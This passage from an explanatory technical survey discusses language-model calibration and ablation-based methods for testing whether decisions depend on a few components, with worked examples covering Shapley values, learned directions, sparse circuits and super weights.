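which is lowest at $p = 0.7$, the calibrated value. Reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has an expected reward of $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. The second goal pushes the model towards certainty, although the evidence for A is the same.

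*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops the first half of this argument into a theory of why base models are often calibrated. It predicts that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning before answering can both break calibration. It also predicts that fine-tuning on example answers will preserve calibration on similar data, because it uses the same loss as base training. But *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that such fine-tuning raised the average log-probability of most outputs whether or not their quality had changed. This finding doesn't directly contradict the theory, because the study compares confidence with the quality of generated text rather than the accuracy of answers.

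*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models with or without the chat template, so the chat format doesn't explain the overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that instruction-tuned models express more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

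Post-trained models may still contain better information about their reliability than their output probabilities provide. *BaseCal* (2026) recovers calibrated confidence from a post-trained model's internal activations. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence more accurately and examined it with the logit lens. The findings suggest that the pretrained model already had this information, and that training mainly changed how late layers turn it into a stated confidence.

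Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a language model's internal activations whether its answer was right. The classifier was correct about 75% of the time across six models. For Qwen2.5-3B, a classifier using the hidden states reached 75%, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common outcome. Such a classifier is useful for deciding which answers to check, but it can detect that an answer is unreliable without identifying the components that produced it.

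### Confidence rises and falls across layers

Calibration also changes from layer to layer. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration...*, asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake. They used the logit lens to measure accuracy and confidence after every layer. In the 32-layer models, the answer emerged around layer 22. Confidence then rose above accuracy for a few layers before the final layers brought it back down. Earlier work had found a similar late correction on multiple-choice questions.

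After correction, Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of 87% and a calibration error of only 0.016 on one dataset. The correction was less complete on a harder dataset, where accuracy was 60% and calibration error was 0.173.

The lens leaves out all later layers, so the final layers do reduce the overconfidence the model would have without them. How they do it is unclear. They could increase the norm of the residual stream, as entropy neurons do, or raise the logits of competing tokens. Singh and colleagues cite entropy neurons as related work but did not ablate any components.

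The correction can also fail. Singh and colleagues tested articles that another language model had rewritten, without changing the claims, so that fake news resembled reputable newspapers and real news resembled tabloids. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, while confidence stayed near 95% in the upper layers. Under the strongest of these attacks, Llama 3 8B was right only 37% of the time on the dataset where it had been almost perfectly calibrated.

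The tone of the text mattered most. In a separate test, rewriting articles in an objective or neutral tone changed the calibration error by −0.03 to +0.10, while sensational or emotional rewriting raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. The same language model wrote all the rewrites, and the researchers can't rule out that such texts would make other tasks harder too. Either way, good calibration on one set of texts doesn't guarantee it on another.

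### Does calibrated confidence show decisiveness?

Even in a well-calibrated model, 99% confidence shows a decisive answer only in the sense that answers given with that confidence are nearly always right. It doesn't show how the network reached the answer, because calibration error depends only on the output probabilities and on which answers were right. Two networks with the same outputs therefore have the same calibration error, however differently they work inside.

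The two twenty-head networks from the earlier example both reach a lead of 10, and they are equally well calibrated if their outputs agree on every question. With the strongest head disabled, the right answer still has a probability of 99.99% in the network whose heads contribute equally, but only 62% in the one with a dominant head. High confidence therefore doesn't show how much the probability of an answer would fall if one component were disabled.

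A very confident output also doesn't show that the components agreed. A margin of 2 can come from two heads that each add 1, or from one that adds 10 and another that subtracts 8. Similarly, low confidence doesn't mean that many components contributed to the decision. If one head adds 0.4 to the margin and all others add nothing, the model is only 60% confident, although that head alone determines its preference.

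## How to test whether influence is concentrated or spread out

Attention weights, activations and output probabilities can't show whether a few components produce a decision, but removing components in groups can. A useful test takes five steps:

1. Turn the claim into a prediction. "Head 7 decides the answer" is too vague to fail. "Removing head 7 takes away at least 80% of the right answer's lead, and keeping only head 7 preserves at least 80%" can fail in two ways.
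2. Measure the lead as a logit difference, on prompts that played no part in choosing the components.
3. Remove the components one at a time and together. Then do the reverse, and remove everything except them.
4. Repeat this with random groups of the same size.
5. Report how many components it takes to preserve a fixed share of the lead, and how many must go before that share is lost.

The share that goes away with a set $S$ is $C(S)$, defined at the start. The share that $S$ preserves on its own is

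$$K(S) = \frac{M_{S} - M_{-\text{all}}}{M - M_{-\text{all}}}$$

where $M_S$ is the lead when only the components in $S$ work normally. *Faithfulness* is the usual name for $K(S)$, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses *completeness* for $1 - C(S)$, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In the earlier example of two networks with twenty heads, preserving 80% of the lead takes sixteen heads in the network with equal heads and one in the other.

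Comparing a chosen set of components with random groups helps avoid treating the set as special when it isn't. In the jet classifier, some random sets of heads did as well as the chosen one. Random groups are a weak comparison if most components do almost nothing on the prompt, so it's better to draw them from the same layers as the chosen set and from components with similarly strong activations.

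### Two networks with the same output

Suppose two networks each have ten components and give the right answer a lead of 10. In the first, component $a$ supplies the whole lead. In the second, either $a$ or $b$ is enough:

$$M_1 = 10a, \qquad M_2 = 10\,(a + b - ab)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are 1 when the component works and 0 when an experimenter has removed it. The other components do nothing.

| Intervention | Lead with one strong cause | Lead with two redundant causes |
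|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Remove $a$ | 0 | 10 |
| Remove $b$ | 10 | 10 |
| Remove $a$ and $b$ | 0 | 0 |
| Keep only $a$ | 10 | 10 |
| Keep only $b$ | 0 | 10 |
| Remove a random pair (average) | 8 | 9.8 |

Keeping only $a$ gives the same result in both networks, so a researcher who looks for the smallest set that preserves the output will report a one-component circuit for each. Removing $a$ and $b$ together doesn't distinguish the networks, but removing $a$ alone or keeping only $b$ does. Destroying the lead takes one removal in the first network and two in the second, which is why both numbers are needed in step 5.

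### Averaging over orderings

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, divides the lead among the components without favouring any order of removal. It starts with everything removed, restores the components one by one, and records how much the lead grows when component $i$ returns. It then averages that gain over all $n!$ possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[M_{P_i(\pi)\,\cup\,\{i\}} - M_{P_i(\pi)}\Big]$$

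where $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of components that return before $i$ in order $\pi$. In the first network, $a$ receives 10. In the second, $a$ adds 10 when it returns before $b$ and nothing when it returns after, so each of the two receives 5. The values always add up to the full effect, and their effective number is 1 in the first network and 2 in the second.

However, two components also receive Shapley values of 5 each if they add 5 independently, or if they produce the lead of 10 only together ($10ab$). Removing $a$ alone distinguishes these cases, because the lead stays the same if the components are redundant, falls by 5 if they are independent, and falls by 10 if both are necessary. Shapley values therefore supplement the group ablations but don't replace them.

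Shapley values take a lot of computation. An exact calculation needs a run for every subset of components, or 1,024 runs for ten components and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small. Researchers can sample random orders instead, but 100 orders of 144 heads still take about 14,400 runs for each prompt. If a head adds 10 in half of those orders and 0 in the rest, its estimated average is 5, with a standard error of 0.5.

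### Six neurons in Llama

Testing every subset is practical for a small group of neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter on the same prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

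On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons changed the model's prediction by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change. Removing six random neurons barely changed most predictions. When the researchers kept only the original six and four others that are important on many kinds of text, and removed the rest of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in those layers, the median change was 0.053.

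They also tested all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers still removed:

| Neurons of the group that remain | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except the strongest and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| All except those two and a third | 2.20 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| Only the strongest and that partner | 0.07 |
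| None | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues describe the group as redundant because removing any one member has almost no effect. This may overstate the redundancy, because KL divergence saturates too. Suppose six neurons each add 1 to the margin of vowel words over all others, so that the margin is 5 with all six and −1 with none. Removing one neuron gives a KL divergence of only 0.005, and removing all six gives 1.27, even though each neuron supplies a sixth of the change in margin and none replaces another. Measuring logit differences for the same 64 subsets would show how much of the pattern comes from neurons replacing one another.

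### How interventions mislead

An ablation can put a network into a state it never reaches on ordinary text. Suppose two neurons are both at 1 in formal text and both at −1 in informal text. Setting one to its average of 0, or to its value from the other kind of text, gives a combination such as (1, 0) or (1, −1), which never occurs naturally. Later layers may respond to that combination in ways unrelated to the neuron's usual role. Replacing an activation with zero causes another problem if the activation is always close to 5, because it removes a constant that later layers rely on. If a component's measured importance depends strongly on the kind of replacement, the test has not established how much the component normally contributes.

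Such damage makes components look more important than they are, while self-repair makes them look less important. The two errors can offset each other, so a moderate measured effect may still be inaccurate. An experimenter can measure part of the self-repair by repeating the ablation with later attention weights and normalization divisors frozen.

Shapley values have these problems too. On average, half of the other components are missing when a component is added back, so most of the measurements come from badly damaged networks.

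### Learned directions that do more than the whole state

Researchers often copy only an activation vector's component along one direction, rather than replacing the whole vector, hoping that this direction represents a concept. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the direction by training it to change the model's answer. A large effect then seems to show that a single direction represents the concept.

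*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared such learned directions with copying the entire vector at the same place, which involves no learning. The comparison covered 78 tasks in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. At 16,489 of 18,221 sites (each site is one part of the sentence at one layer), the learned direction changed the answer significantly more than the whole vector did.

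A part can exceed the whole if the rest of the vector pulls the other way. Suppose the two runs differ by $\Delta = (4, 0)$ at some position, and a later attention head's score for that position changes by four times the second entry. Copying the whole difference doesn't affect the score. But copying only the part along the diagonal direction $d = (0.71, 0.71)$ adds

$$d\,(d \cdot \Delta) = (2, 2)$$

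which raises the score by 8, although the runs don't differ in the second entry at all. The remaining part, (2, −2), would lower the score by 8 and cancel the effect. Softmax turns this into a dramatic change. If the position's attention weight was 0.01, it rises to 0.97, so the head now copies information that it would ignore in both ordinary runs.

Much of the measured excess depends on changes in attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention weights, 58% of the summed excess disappeared, while copying whole vectors still had 90% of its usual effect. In one film review, copying the whole vector at the word "cherished" in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer 9% of the way to the opposite verdict. Copying only the learned direction moved it 86% of the way, but only 9% when attention was frozen. Freezing removes every effect that works by changing the attention weights,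 so these figures don't isolate the mechanism in the example above.

Most of the excess comes from the training goal of DAS, which normally keeps rewarding larger effects. When the researchers instead trained directions to match the whole vector's effect, the results stayed close to it. They therefore recommend reporting each learned effect with the whole vector's effect, the ratio of the two, and the result with attention frozen. A learned effect isn't evidence that the network uses a site if the whole vector has no effect there. At 4,300 sites, learned directions had mostly small effects even though the researchers found no significant effect of the whole vector, alone or together with one other part of the sentence.

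A learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector, but this doesn't prove that the direction is wrong. Researchers have disputed whether such effects are illusions or can still be meaningful, and the size of the effect can't settle the question.

### How many components real computations use

Circuits found for narrow tasks are a tiny part of the network but still contain many components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* examined how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. About 200 feed-forward neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, measured in logit differences. The model has about 459,000 such neurons at every token position. The circuit count leaves out attention, and the test sentences followed a few fixed templates.

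Circuit size also depends on the unit counted. When the researchers counted entries of the feed-forward blocks' output vectors instead of neurons, the circuits were about 100 times larger. A single neuron can write to all 4,096 entries of a block's output vector, so a cause concentrated in a few neurons can be spread over many entries.

Training can make circuits smaller still. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. Of 15 predictions they examined, 14 kept at least 95% of their probability with no more than 50 neurons, and the median was 12. In another example, the full model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Keeping only 11 neurons preserved 95% of that probability, and removing them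 left 20%. The circuit looks less complete in log-odds, reaching about 2.6 compared with 3.9 for the full model, because near certainty a small change in probability is a large change in log-odds.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero. They compared a sparse and an ordinary model that predicted Python code about equally well, and removed as much of each as possible while keeping a chosen level of performance on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. The circuits that remained were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse model, and deleting them severely damaged performance. Two models can therefore predict equally well but differ greatly in how many parts they use. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000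 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, so developers have little reason to build large ones.

A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), also found smaller circuits in sparse models, clearly on two tasks and less consistently on another. It then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found about 30 components that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10. A small set of components that produces the right output may therefore be a new mechanism created by removing the others.

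Other checks supported this suspicion. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the original model but equally to all tokens in the circuit. In a second task, many circuits that were learned from prompts with one man and one woman failed completely when both people had the same gender, while the original model was right 81% of the time.

Layer normalization helps make small circuits look sufficient. Suppose 20 components each add 0.5 towards the right answer, for a total of 10, and the final normalization divides by 5, which gives a lead of 2. If a researcher keeps only two components, their total is 1. But removing the others also shortens the vector being normalized, and if the divisor falls to 0.5, the lead is again 2. The two components seem to produce the full lead, although they supply only a tenth of the signal. If the researcher freezes the divisor at 5, their lead is only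 0.2. When the replication froze the divisors, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same performance. In one model, the larger circuits behaved more like the original on new prompts, but in another they behaved less like it, so freezing doesn't fully solve the problem.

These results weaken the claim that the small circuits describe the original computation, but they don't refute the 16-fold difference. The replication mostly replaced removed activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. For the pronoun task, the replication's author estimates that using averages would give circuits of about 100 components instead of 10. A researcher who commented on the replication recommends removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the supposedly irrelevant components, instead of all of them at once, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination of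 removals.

It's unclear how much of ordinary text prediction works through small groups of neurons. Shilov and colleagues ran their method on 10 million new prompts and allowed groups of up to 128 neurons. For 10.3% of the prompts, a group was necessary and sufficient for what the feed-forward neurons of at least one layer contributed, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The figure fell to 3.3% when the same group had to account for at least twelve layers. The remaining prompts may depend on widely shared computation, or the method may have missed the relevant groups. For example, it intervened only at the last token, so it could not find groups that work across several positions.

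### When a single part is critical

Some components are critical on their own. Shilov and colleagues also tested a group that copies names from earlier in the text. Removing one of its neurons raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the other members could not make up for its loss.

The most extreme cases are single weights, of which a language model has billions. Apple's *the super weight* reports that Llama 7B can no longer produce meaningful text after the removal of one weight, while removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger, does little harm. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set such weights to zero in five models. They measured perplexity and accuracy on four-option science questions, where guessing gives 25%:

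| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 61% → 27% |
| OLMo 7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73% → 61% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 82% → 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80% → 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 81% → 25% |

In five other models, setting the two largest weights to zero had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because the researchers chose which weights to test by size. For the five models in the table, they used weights that earlier researchers had identified by the extreme activations that super weights cause.

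Removing a super weight damages nearly everything the model does, so the weight doesn't explain why the model prefers one particular answer. A test for concentration should therefore include unrelated tasks. If performance drops as much on those tasks as on the original one, the whole network depends on the removed weight, and it isn't the source of the decision. Super weights are also poor choices for training. Training only the 4,096 top-ranked candidates in OLMo 1B lowered its accuracy from 61% to 26%, while training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64%.

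Tigges and colleagues published a direction for sentiment in Pythia 1.4B, learned with distributed alignment search (DAS). Copying the vectors' component along this direction from one prompt to another, at every position of one layer, moved the model's answer by 109.8% of the distance between the two original answers. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85% to 137%. Copying the whole layer gives exactly 100%, so a result above 100% isn't evidence of a better direction. In six other models, the results ranged from 79% to 199%.

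Logistic regression gives more cautious evidence. It found a direction that separates positive from negative texts, and that direction scored 71% even though its training did not reward changing the answer. So one direction can carry most of the effect of sentiment on this task. This doesn't mean that a single neuron or head produced it, since a direction can combine all entries of the residual stream, and many earlier components can contribute to it.

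### Concentrated causes that look spread out

Normalization can also hide real concentration. In a long text, softmax divides attention among so many tokens that even a high score may give a small weight. If one token's score is $s$ higher than the scores of the other $n-1$ tokens, its weight is

$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n - 1}$$

With a lead of 8, the weight and the effective number of tokens change as follows:

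| Tokens in the text | Weight of the top token | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 19 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 1,180 |

If the other tokens' value vectors are zero, the head's entire output comes from the top token at every length, so removing that token's value vector would remove the whole output. Yet the attention map for the longest text makes it look as if over a thousand tokens contribute. The output does become weaker, because the head passes on only 3% of the top token's vector instead of 97%. To keep a weight of 0.9, the token's lead would have to grow from 6.8 at 100 tokens to 13.7 at 100,000.

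Gao and colleagues found a related case in a weight-sparse model that has to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One head attends almost equally to all tokens and averages a signal that is active only at opening brackets. Its attention map is nearly flat, even though only those brackets determine the result. A later head then uses softmax as a threshold on the average to detect whether the list is nested.

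This explanation predicted two errors, and both occurred. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list could make the model close the list with two brackets. When a nested list was very long, the model closed it with only one, because the same brackets contribute less to an average over more tokens. Two opening brackets among 100 tokens average 0.02, while one among ten averages 0.1. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so the dilution isn't specific to sparse weights.
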